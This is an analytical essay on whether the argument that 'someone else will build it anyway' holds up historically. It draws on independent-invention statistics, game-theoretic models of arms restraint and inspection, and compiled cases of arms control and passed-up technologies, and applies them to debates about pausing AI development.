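# Does "someone else will build it anyway" hold up historically?

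## The claim and how history can test it

People who work on a dangerous technology often defend their work by arguing that if they stopped, a competitor would build the same thing, so they would lose their lead without reducing the danger. Supporters of the American hydrogen bomb argued this way in 1950, with the Soviet Union as the competitor. People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), describes a common worry that developers who agreed to delay would only leave the technology to less scrupulous ones.

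The argument rests on a prediction that if one party stops, someone else will build the technology anyway. In many past cases, governments cancelled weapons, scientists suspended experiments or states signed treaties. What their competitors did next is evidence for or against the prediction.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Someone else will build it anyway" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

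The replacement claim is that if a person or firm stops, another will take its place. The writer Brian Potter recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray. If Bell had given up that winter, the world would very probably have had telephones at about the same date. To test a replacement claim, a historian has to find out how many other people had the necessary skill and were already working on the same thing.

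The rival claim is that if this country or company stops, its competitor will build the technology. Testing it means checking whether the competitor had a programme, how far that programme had got, whether it began as a reaction to the first side's work, and whether it continued after the first side stopped. The replacement claim can be true when the rival claim is false. For example, a state may be able to replace every physicist who resigns from its weapons laboratory while its adversary has no such laboratory.

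The eventual claim is that somebody will build the technology some day, whatever anyone does now. Testing it takes a very long historical record, because one competitor's programme can't settle what will eventually happen. Even a long record could confirm the claim but not refute it, since a technology that doesn't exist yet may still be built. The claim is also the weakest reason to build. Even if a weapon is certain to exist by 2200, stopping work on it this year might still achieve something.

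Stopping takes several forms too. Restraint is the general term for when an actor that can develop a technology, or nearly can, doesn't develop it or stops partway, for reasons other than failure to make it work. Maas uses the word more narrowly, for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely. A norm is a shared expectation that people won't do something, which they enforce through reputation rather than law. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. A moratorium is an agreed stop, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. A government can also cancel a project on its own, without a norm, treaty or moratorium.

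### Five outcomes, with delay kept apart

Once somebody has held back, or has tried to hold others back, the technology can meet one of five fates.

- Never built: Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, roughly 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, stayed on the drawing board, according to Maas's Verfassungsblog essay.
- Built in secret: the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention against such weapons.
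- Built late: England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries, Maas writes, because of a mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them.
- Built but not used: Germany manufactured nerve agents during the Second World War and never used them on the battlefield.
- Built without delay: the US government tried to contain strong encryption in the 1990s with export controls, which largely failed because code is so easy to copy and send, as the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, recounts.

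The sawmills show why delay and prevention need separate categories. If we ask only whether England has mechanised sawmills today, the case supports "someone will build it anyway", but we leave out a delay of several centuries. During that delay, the same case would have counted as a successful prohibition, because "never built" can only mean "not built by the date of the count".

Delaying a technology can also be valuable, depending on what else arrives in the meantime. Sandberg points out that there was no obvious reason vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. He argues that if they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. Ships would still have crossed the Atlantic. A builder who says that stopping achieves nothing therefore has to show both that the delay would end and that it would be worthless, and builders seldom argue the second point.

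### Independent invention

The best general support for the claim comes from the history of ordinary invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on any single inventor. Robert Merton, the sociologist of science, had 261 examples by 1961. He went further and proposed that all discoveries, including those that only one person seems to have made, are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Kevin Kelly (2010) drew the boldest conclusion, that replaying history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

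Such lists don't give the total number of inventions, so they can't show how often independent invention happens. The economist Matt Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?* that a collection of examples shows only that it can happen. He looked for actual rates in several sources. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on, from which he infers a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. A near-complete record of work on protein structures gave a rate of 2.9 per cent. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented first gave a rate of about 0.02 per cent of patents.

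Potter got a very different answer by starting from famous inventions. Of about 190 historically important ones made between 1800 and 1970, he found that 105 had more than one serious effort or workable description behind them, and that in 72 cases at least two parties succeeded or came close. The results differ mostly because of which inventions were counted. Important problems attract more people, and in Clancy's own evidence, protein structures that looked valuable in advance drew far more teams. Governments rarely restrain a technology they expect to be trivial, so the cases that matter for the claim are probably closer to Potter's figures than to the patent office's, which counts in the claim's favour.

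A little arithmetic makes the difference concrete. Let p be the chance in any one year that somebody else makes a given discovery, and suppose that p stays constant. The chance that nobody has made it after n years is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2 to 3 per cent, Clancy calculates, the chance that the discovery is still missing after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. With p at 10 per cent, which he offers as an illustration for an important idea, it is 12 per cent. For any p above zero the chance shrinks towards nothing as the years pass, so the eventual claim comes out true at both rates. But the average wait is 1/p, which is ten years at 10 per cent and forty years at 2.5 per cent. If restraint works at all in this model, it works by lowering p, and the result shows up as delay. (Clancy warns that p may not be constant: surrounding knowledge may make a missed discovery easier, or the field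 may move on and forget the question.)

The lists also omit every discovery that nobody made. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his own publications, reports fitting a Poisson distribution to the Ogburn–Thomas and Merton lists. This standard formula for how often independent chance events coincide predicted almost all of the variation in how many people shared each discovery. It also gives the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes. If possible discoveries had one discoverer each on average, about 37 per cent would have none. Simonton concluded that total failures must be common and that technical advance is "to a large measure indeterminate". Kelly cites Simonton's work as evidence that inventors are interchangeable. They may be, but it is still possible that none of them makes a given discovery.

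Merton himself limited the argument in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), writing that the "inevitability" of a discovery holds only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. Historians know who succeeded, but usually don't know how many others worked on the problem and failed. If a funder cut the number of people working on it far enough, Merton argued, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He worried that research councils would do this accidentally by giving only one grant per topic, whereas a treaty or funding ban does it deliberately.

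These lists are also hard to apply to rivals, because they count independent inventors, and competitors watch each other. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed vulcanised rubber, but Hancock apparently began by working backwards from a sample of Goodyear's product, so *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* treats the pair as a case of copying. If Goodyear had stopped, Hancock might never have started. When a rival builds because it has seen the first builder succeed, the first builder helped cause the outcome that supposedly made stopping pointless.

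It is less clear what happens when research communities cannot follow each other's work. Clancy reviews a study of the First World War, when the share of scientists' citations going to work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent. The titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike with each year of fighting. He also cites a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years until a Soviet colleague helped him after the Cold War. Clancy thinks the main trunk of knowledge is robust and the branches are not. That seems about right, but it doesn't settle whether a particular weapon belongs to the trunk or the branches.

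### The completion conjecture and its opposite

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the eventual claim most carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he called it the Technological Completion Conjecture. According to the conjecture, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological effort does not "effectively cease". Bostrom reasons that a capability nobody funds may still arrive by an indirect route, or that general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

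Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do it, even though research in general continues. He adds that having a capability does not mean using it.

Sandberg grants that the conjecture is false if taken literally, since there are vastly more possible machines than finite resources could ever build. He finds this objection uninteresting and cares instead about whether a civilisation could get any significant capability it wanted. His examples include Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, which was conceived in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991, though the machining of Babbage's day could probably have produced it. The case supports the claim that such a machine will eventually be built, but it also shows that a feasible machine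 can go unbuilt for well over a century.

The computer scientist Bill Joy argued the opposite in his 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He thought that no shield against the coming technologies would work and that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" (quoted in Maas). He drew on the history of nuclear and biological arms control. Relinquishment can succeed permanently only if Bostrom's second exception comes true and stays true. Sandberg doubts that it would. He finds none of the bans he reviews watertight, and expects that somebody will sooner or later develop any deadly technology that is cheap and easy to hide. He therefore argues for changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come first. The conjecture counts against a permanent ban, but not against a well-timed delay.

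### Why a technology is missing

A technology that people once discussed but nobody has built may have been infeasible, useless or too expensive, or people may have deliberately held back from building it. Only the last explanation counts against the claim that someone else will build it anyway.

Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, but the materials of the time would almost certainly not have allowed a working one. Human reproductive cloning is illegal in most countries, and Sandberg thinks the bans hold because very few people want it. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of both cost and concern about risk, so they don't fit a single category. By contrast, Maas attributes the American decision not to pursue a range of exotic nuclear delivery systems to worries about risk and to treaty commitments, which makes it a clear case of restraint.

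A technology can also be missing because nobody has thought of it, even though nobody has refused to build it. The ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to a history that the blog (Roughly) Daily cites.

The same case can support different conclusions. Maas lists military weather control among the technologies that treaties ended. Sandberg also counts the 1977 convention against it as one of the more successful bans, but notes that cloud seeding in the Vietnam War was limited and unreliable and that militarily useful weather control has never existed. If he is right about the technology, states gave up very little. Maas warns of the opposite mistake, which is to look back on a real decision to hold off and assume that the technology could never have worked, and that everyone would have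 raced to build it if it could. Choosing between such readings requires finding out what the decision-makers believed at the time, and whether anyone else with the same means and motive went ahead.

Selection biases the record of restraint in both directions. Failed arms control leaves visible weapons, while cancelled proposals end up in footnotes or classified files, so Maas suspects that known cases of restraint are an undercount. But collections of such cases, like those compiled by Maas and the research group AI Impacts, will also include technologies that nobody much wanted, since those were the easiest to give up. Secrecy also makes restraint look more common than it was, because a hidden programme is counted as "never built" until an archive opens or a defector talks.

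When both sides build, nobody observes what the second side would have done had the first stopped, and no archive can fully settle that question. Builders who believe a rival will build anyway go ahead themselves, which removes the chance to test that belief directly.

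## Formal models of when rivals hold back

When the historical record can't show what a rival would have done, game theorists can model what each side wants and work out when holding back would be in its interest. Their results depend on the payoffs they assume, but they show which facts about a case matter to the claim that someone else would have built it anyway.

### A two-player arms game

Suppose two states can each build a weapon or hold back. A state gets T if it builds alone, R if both hold back, P if both build and S if only the other builds, with T > R > P > S. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, since T beats R and P beats S. If they play only once, both build, so each is right that the other would have built the weapon anyway. Both get P, although both would have preferred R.

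Rivals usually face each other year after year, so each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose each side holds back until it discovers the other has cheated, then builds in every period after that. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state places on the next period compared with this one, and let k be the number of periods it takes to discover cheating.

A state that keeps the bargain gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets T for k periods and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ). Keeping the bargain is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ, which rearranges to

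δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. δ must therefore be at least 0.5 if it takes one period to detect cheating, about 0.87 if it takes five, and about 0.93 if it takes ten.

Those numbers are easier to meet than they look. If a period is a year, a δ of 0.93 means discounting the future at about 7 per cent a year. A government that discounts at 5 per cent would keep this bargain even if cheating took fourteen years to discover. But the condition shows only that restraint can last. Both sides building for ever is also an equilibrium, however patient they are, because neither could do better by changing course alone.

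### A lead that survives discovery

The fourteen years depend on the generous assumption that discovery puts the two sides level again. A state that has built in secret for several years may stay ahead. If it gets L after discovery, where L is larger than P, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − L). With L = 2, the same government could tolerate eight years of undetected cheating instead of fourteen. Once L reaches 3, the value of R, getting caught no longer leaves the cheat worse off than keeping the bargain would have. The right-hand side is then 1, and no δ below 1 is high enough to meet the condition.

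Detection therefore has to come while the other side can still respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls this available time the response window and models how it shrinks during a pause in AI development between two powers. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so the later a secret restart begins, the faster it would close the gap. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. The pact stops being worth its monitoring costs at month 18.9, even though both sides have complied throughout. Gan's inputs are illustrative, not estimates, but the mechanism is general. An agreement that is sound when the parties sign it can become unsound as the surrounding technology improves.

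### When neither side wants the weapon

Some technologies are so dangerous that a state would rather nobody had them, even if it could be the only owner. In that case R > T > P > S, and the condition for lasting restraint holds at any δ and any k, because cheating brings no gain.

Both sides may still build. Holding back alone remains the worst outcome, so a state that expects its rival to build will build too. Let q be the probability it gives to the rival holding back. Restraint is the better choice when

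q ≥ (P − S)/[(R − T) + (P − S)].

With R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a state needs to be only one-third confident that its rival will hold back for holding back to be worthwhile. If holding back alone would be a catastrophe, say S = −7, it needs to be 80 per cent confident. Here the claim that a rival will build anyway can be self-fulfilling, since each side builds only because it expects the other to.

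In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how danger can lead purely selfish competitors to hold back. Two firms choose how fast to develop a technology, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes more likely as development runs ahead of safety. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, holding back is also an equilibrium, and at high risk, racing is no longer one. As in the simple game, restraint is harder to sustain when it takes longer for a firm to see its rival's progress.

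*Racing to Ruin* (2026) also concludes that cooperation is easier when the technology is more dangerous, because the harm from racing continues indefinitely, whereas a firm that stops first loses ground only until its rival notices and stops too. Monitoring therefore also helps by showing each side when the other has stopped. But both results require the danger to fall on everyone and both sides to recognise it. They do not apply to a weapon that mainly threatens the enemy, and a government that thinks the risk is exaggerated is still in the prisoner's dilemma.

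### Why states refuse inspection

Inspection can make detection very fast, yet states rarely agree to it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors learn too much. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles may also find out how to attack the base.

In their model one state may arm in secret while the other watches and can respond with war or an arms build-up of its own. Each attempt to arm costs c and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. A deal without inspections is possible if and only if

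δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλW − c.

G is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict, and W is how much better off a state is with the new weapon than under punishment for cheating. The left side is the chance that cheating comes to light, multiplied by the most the cheat could forfeit. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With invented values of λ = 0.1, G = 10, W = 50, c = 1 and δ close to 1, spies must catch at least a third of failed attempts. If W is only 25, the required share falls below 6 per cent.

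Where spying doesn't reveal enough, the arming state has to open itself to inspection. The deal then also requires that the inspecting side not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If inspection revealed nothing of military use beyond whether the state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This is consistent with the earlier result about a lasting lead, because such a lead comes from building unobserved. With good enough inspection, a state that cheats gains no more than it would have without a deal.

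Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of rivalry. One is Iraq between 1990 and 2003, where war came even though Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. Iraq planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

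Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but reached no agreement on land or air forces. Conscripts and commercial aircraft factories could switch to military use quickly, so limits on land and air forces needed inspectors. Inspection had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept it at home. Its war stocks were very low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if inspectors exposed the shortage, France would stop trusting Britain's promise of protection.

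The third test compares Cold War negotiations. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites had made each side much better at monitoring the other without its help. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles (1980–83), the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, which ended in the 1987 treaty, it proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of others.

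This is good evidence about why particular negotiations failed, since much of it comes from officials' internal papers. But officials who dislike a deal for other reasons may use inspections as a convenient objection. The theory also covers only negotiated limits, so it can't explain why a government sometimes cancels a weapon without asking for anything in return.

### Telling weapons from civilian technology

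*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, offers another explanation for the missile talks. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known centres. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this separation mattered independently of better satellites, because American analysts could now tell the two apart.

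Vaynman and Volpe classify technologies in two ways. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, judging by physical appearance, development, deployment and the speed of conversion. The second, which they call integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When military and civilian uses look alike, verification requires more intrusive inspection. When a technology is widely used, inspectors see more secrets unrelated to the agreement. The table gives counts for the 29 historical episodes, covering 24 technologies, that they examined.

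| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Episodes | With some agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | 3 | Nuclear and chemical weapons |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, recent drones |

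Anti-satellite weapons illustrate the problem in the bottom row. The superpowers tried to limit them three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans said they would never use it that way but struggled to find a way to prove it. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified and that inspections would expose too much. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to face the same problem. They suggest that restricting how other states use such technologies might work better than restricting which ones they possess, although a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

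The pattern is striking, but the table counts many kinds of limits as agreements, including export controls and limits that victors imposed on defeated countries, which are the only agreements for airships, railcars and torpedoes. A cap on artillery also still allows states to have plenty of it. The one agreement in the bottom row, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system. The table is therefore better evidence about when states can negotiate limits than about when a technology goes unbuilt.

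### More than two actors

When many actors are capable of building a technology, even strong individual restraint may not prevent it from being built. If each of n actors independently builds it with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5 per cent, that chance is 23 per cent with five actors and 92 per cent with fifty. To lower the chance to 23 per cent with fifty actors, each would have to be about ten times less likely to build.

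Independence is usually a bad assumption, because governments and laboratories read the same research, respond to the same crises and watch each other. Suppose each of the fifty has a 1 per cent chance of building in nine years out of ten, and a 41 per cent chance in the tenth, a crisis year. The average is still 5 per cent, but the chance that somebody builds in a given year is now about 46 per cent. If all fifty always made the same decision, that chance would be 5 per cent. Shared influences make it more likely that everyone holds back, and also that many build at once.

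The number of actors matters even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that when agents who each want the common good decide alone whether to do something that affects everyone, they will go ahead more often than is best. If each of fifty laboratories has an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful project as beneficial, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of them proceeds. To keep the whole group's risk at 5 per cent, each laboratory would have to cut its own to about 0.1 per cent. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins from the parallel with auctions, where the winner may well be the bidder who overestimated the prize. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage acting alone.

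The unilateralist's curse applies less well to arms races than to research. States often build weapons for their own advantage, knowing that others will suffer, and in those cases the problem is conflicting interests rather than honest error. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor in weapons technology. It also quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that conformity might not have improved history overall, because much progress came from people whom their contemporaries opposed.

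### Predictions for the historical cases

The models give four predictions that later evidence can support or contradict.

- Restraint should last longer where rivals can discover cheating quickly, especially without inspectors. Where detection is slow, more programmes should turn out to have continued in secret.
- Restraint should be harder to maintain as the number of capable actors grows, unless the same considerations hold all of them back.
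- Restraint should fail more often where the first builder gains a lead that survives discovery, and less often where that gain is small or the danger falls on everyone.
- States should find it easier to agree on verified limits where weapons look different from civilian technology. A lasting, well-verified ban on something widely used and hard to tell from ordinary industry would count against Vaynman and Volpe.

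## Collections of cases: how often restraint held

Several researchers have compiled lists of cases in which people tried to limit a technology or gave one up. The easiest to count is a table of 44 entries in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The entries range from rules of war in ancient Indian texts to the 2008 convention against cluster munitions. They include treaties, rulers' decrees and tacit understandings between enemies.

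CNAS counts an attempt as successful if it restrained states' development, production, deployment or use of a weapon. An agreement can succeed despite some violations. The table leaves out weapons that nobody tried to limit, although most of the time states compete in military technology without any limits.

### Attempts to limit weapons

The table's verdicts are short phrases, such as "generally successful, with some exceptions", so they have to be grouped before they can be counted. The outcomes of three ancient Indian rules are unknown. Of the other 41 attempts, 16 succeeded, 13 partly succeeded, 6 held for a time and then ended, and 6 failed. The success rate is 39 per cent counting only clear successes, 71 per cent including partial ones, and 85 per cent including temporary restraint as well.

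The results look different when we separate limits on using a weapon from limits on having it. We count a ban that covers both in the second row of the tally below.

| What the limit covered | Attempts | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Held for a time | Failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Use in war | 16 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Development, production or possession | 10 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Deployment, testing or numbers | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
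| Spread to other states | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 41 | 16 | 13 | 6 | 6 |

Five of the six failures are rules about using weapons in war. They are among the best-known failures of arms control, including the 1899 ban on gas shells and the attempts to protect cities from bombing. But they are weak evidence about whether a rival will build a weapon, because a state can break a rule on use only with weapons it already has.

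The rules that fared worst allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others. The four rules of this kind covered submarines, landmines, incendiary weapons and the bombing of undefended cities. Three failed and one had mixed success. Of the twelve complete bans on using a weapon, nine succeeded at least partly.

Six limits held for a time and then ended. Four of them restricted weapons that the great powers valued: large navies, missile defences, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe. CNAS says the limits on the last three collapsed as the world became multipolar. The United States left the missile defence treaty because it worried about North Korea and Iran, and Russia complained that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not bind China. This fits the prediction that restraint gets harder as the number of capable actors grows, although Russia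 was also testing missiles that the intermediate-range treaty banned.

The line between lasting and temporary success is arbitrary. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns effectively stopped firearm production for about 250 years, which counts as a success even though it ended, while the treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted 32 years and counts as a collapse. The verdicts also date from 2022, when restraint over anti-satellite weapons was still holding, though CNAS already considered it under threat.

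A bigger problem is that few of the successes concern weapons that were never built. Of the 16 clear successes, nine concern weapons that somebody had already made, such as poison, expanding bullets and neutron bombs. Four keep weapons out of particular places: Antarctica, outer space, the moon and the seabed. Only three concern types of weapon that no military has adopted: large-scale environmental weapons, ammunition whose fragments X-rays can't detect, and blinding lasers.

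Even these three cases are weaker evidence of restraint than they look. The first covers weather control, which, as Sandberg points out, has never existed in a militarily useful form. Undetectable fragments make wounds harder to treat but don't stop a soldier any better than ordinary ones. That leaves blinding lasers, which many militaries could build and would find somewhat useful. But armies are still allowed to use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, so they gave up less than the word "ban" suggests.

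A partial success can also leave out the strongest military powers. The 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines counts as "generally successful", and by 2016 some 158 states had no stockpiles, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A government could learn very little from that rating about whether its main rival would give up landmines.

### Which weapons states give up

CNAS draws on two legal scholars who asked why some limits work. Sean Watts names six properties that affect how well a weapon tolerates regulation:

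- Effectiveness: weapons that give unprecedented access to enemy targets, or dominance over an enemy, resist regulation.
- Novelty: the record is mixed. States tried to regulate bombing from the air when it was new but resisted limits on submarines.
- Deployment: a weapon that armed forces already use widely is hard to take away.
- Medical compatibility: weapons are harder to ban if military hospitals can treat the wounds they cause.
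- Disruptiveness: powerful states try to suppress weapons that threaten the existing order, but rarely succeed.
- Notoriety: public disapproval can make a weapon easier to regulate.

Rebecca Crootof looks only at weapons bans and lists eight factors that affect whether they succeed. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can use it without hitting civilians. It is less likely to succeed if the weapon has proved its military worth, or if nothing else can do the same job. It helps if the ban is narrow and clear, if it builds on an earlier rule, and if campaigners and the public support it, though Crootof calls this last factor "far from decisive". The eighth factor is how many states join and which ones, since a ban achieves little if the states that have the weapon stay out.

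CNAS combines these ideas into two factors, desirability and feasibility. Desirability means whether states want the limit at all, and it depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible it seems. A weapon can seem horrible because of the injuries it causes, because it kills indiscriminately or because it could destabilise a crisis. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether states can comply with it in practice, whether they can verify that others comply, and how few states need to agree.

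Submarines show why being able to comply is a separate condition. States agreed on rules for how submarines should treat merchant ships, and at first followed them in wartime. But the rules proved impractical for the way submarines fought, so states stopped following them, and better inspection would not have prevented this.

All three accounts agree that military usefulness matters most. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical weapons, yet states have been far more willing to give up chemical ones, because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective. But usefulness doesn't explain everything. Most states don't use gas, even though the mere threat of it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. CNAS attributes this restraint partly to horror and partly to fear of retaliation. Germany, for instance, used poison gas extensively during the Second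 World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

Sandberg reached similar conclusions from a different set of cases, many of them civilian. He thinks bans can work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, if few people want it, or if one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail if people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. He adds that bans restrain research and commerce more than use, because most researchers and companies want to stay within the law, while drug smugglers are already breaking it.

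The agreement between these authors is weaker evidence than it seems, because their cases overlap and they knew how each one ended when they named the conditions. A weapon that states gave up can also look useless in hindsight simply because they gave it up. A fair test would rate a weapon's military value from documents written before the ban and only then check the result. Neither CNAS nor Sandberg did this. The four accounts do offer a reasonable list of conditions to look for, and it suggests that the rival claim will hold up best for weapons with a unique military use.

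### Valuable technologies that people passed up

If people mostly give up what they don't want, the interesting cases are those in which they gave up something valuable. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but didn't pursue it, either because the harms would mainly have fallen on others or because of ethical concerns. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and have investigated three that looked promising.

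The estimates in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* are rough orders of magnitude. Geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention to cool the planet, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Limits on nuclear power cost $1 billion to $10 billion and lead to 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. Earlier trials that deliberately infected volunteers with COVID-19 could have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. The project's own summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, puts the cost of limits on nuclear power higher, at tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases, and says only that infection trials could have saved "many thousands" of lives.

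Nuclear power shows that one country can hold back while another builds. In the United States, local opponents defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay in 1964. Italy turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. France remained much more willing to build. Other countries went on using nuclear power after Italy's referendum, but Italy's decision still determined what happened in Italy. A French reactor doesn't threaten Italians the way a neighbour's bomb would, so the Italian government had no need to match it.

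Restraint can also make a technology less attractive to everyone else. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a roughly constant fraction. Then public opposition and regulation raised costs, by a factor of ten in the United States according to AI Impacts. They also meant that engineers had fewer new plants to learn from. If each doubling cut costs by 20 per cent, for example, three doublings would bring the cost down to 51 per cent of where it started, and six would bring it down to 26 per cent. When some countries stop building, costs therefore fall more slowly for the rest. A rival's progress depends on ours for any technology that gets cheaper with shared experience, though people who argue that someone else will build it anyway usually assume that it doesn't.

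In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then expose them to the disease, which can produce results faster than waiting for them to catch it. The first such trial of a COVID-19 vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. Challenge trials have long been rare. Researchers ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, compared with about 6,000 trials of treatments and vaccines for COVID-19 alone. Research ethics committees get blamed if a trial they approved goes badly, but get little credit if it goes well.

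No vaccine company infected volunteers in defiance of regulators, despite a race with enormous stakes for the world. AI Impacts speculates that a company that did so would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps gone out of business. This restraint is weak evidence against the claim that someone else will build it anyway, because the company may have had little to gain.

The project itself calls this doubt the biggest reason to question its cases. The world would have benefited hugely from getting vaccines two months earlier, but Pfizer and Moderna would not obviously have earned more, because demand wasn't changing that quickly. Much of the gain from nuclear power would be cleaner air, which power companies can't charge for. The temptation may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. But someone could still have captured some of the value. Switching from coal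 to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and governments exist partly to pursue such public benefits.

The estimates therefore show what society gave up rather than what the competitor gave up, which we would need to know to test the rival claim. The three cases can't give a success rate either, since the researchers chose them because they looked like restraint.

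### Failures that look like restraint

Maas's longlist of about 160 candidate cases is the largest collection and the least finished. It covers technologies that people delayed, abandoned after development or never pursued, whether one party decided alone, several decided together or outsiders imposed limits. Maas rates the strength of restraint in each case, but he describes the ratings as subjective and says that many cases need much more investigation. The share of successes on the list would not measure how often restraint held, because cases were included for looking like restraint.

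One objection is that many of these technologies disappeared because they didn't work well enough or cost too much. Electric cars are an example. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas writes that they had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. But touring requires range, which the batteries of the day couldn't provide. Better batteries are an important part of why electric cars have returned.

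A weaker version of his account is defensible. Electric cars may have seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and didn't need a hand crank, so the technology and its image were hard to separate. If buyers had cared more about exhaust fumes, manufacturers might have invested more in batteries and improved them sooner. But nobody held back from building electric cars because they thought the cars were dangerous. Electric cars lost to a competitor, so their failure isn't evidence about whether people can resist a technology they want.

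Other entries have the same problem, because they describe delays that involved no decision to hold back. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Maas suggests that neural network research fell behind for decades because money and attention went to a different approach to AI.

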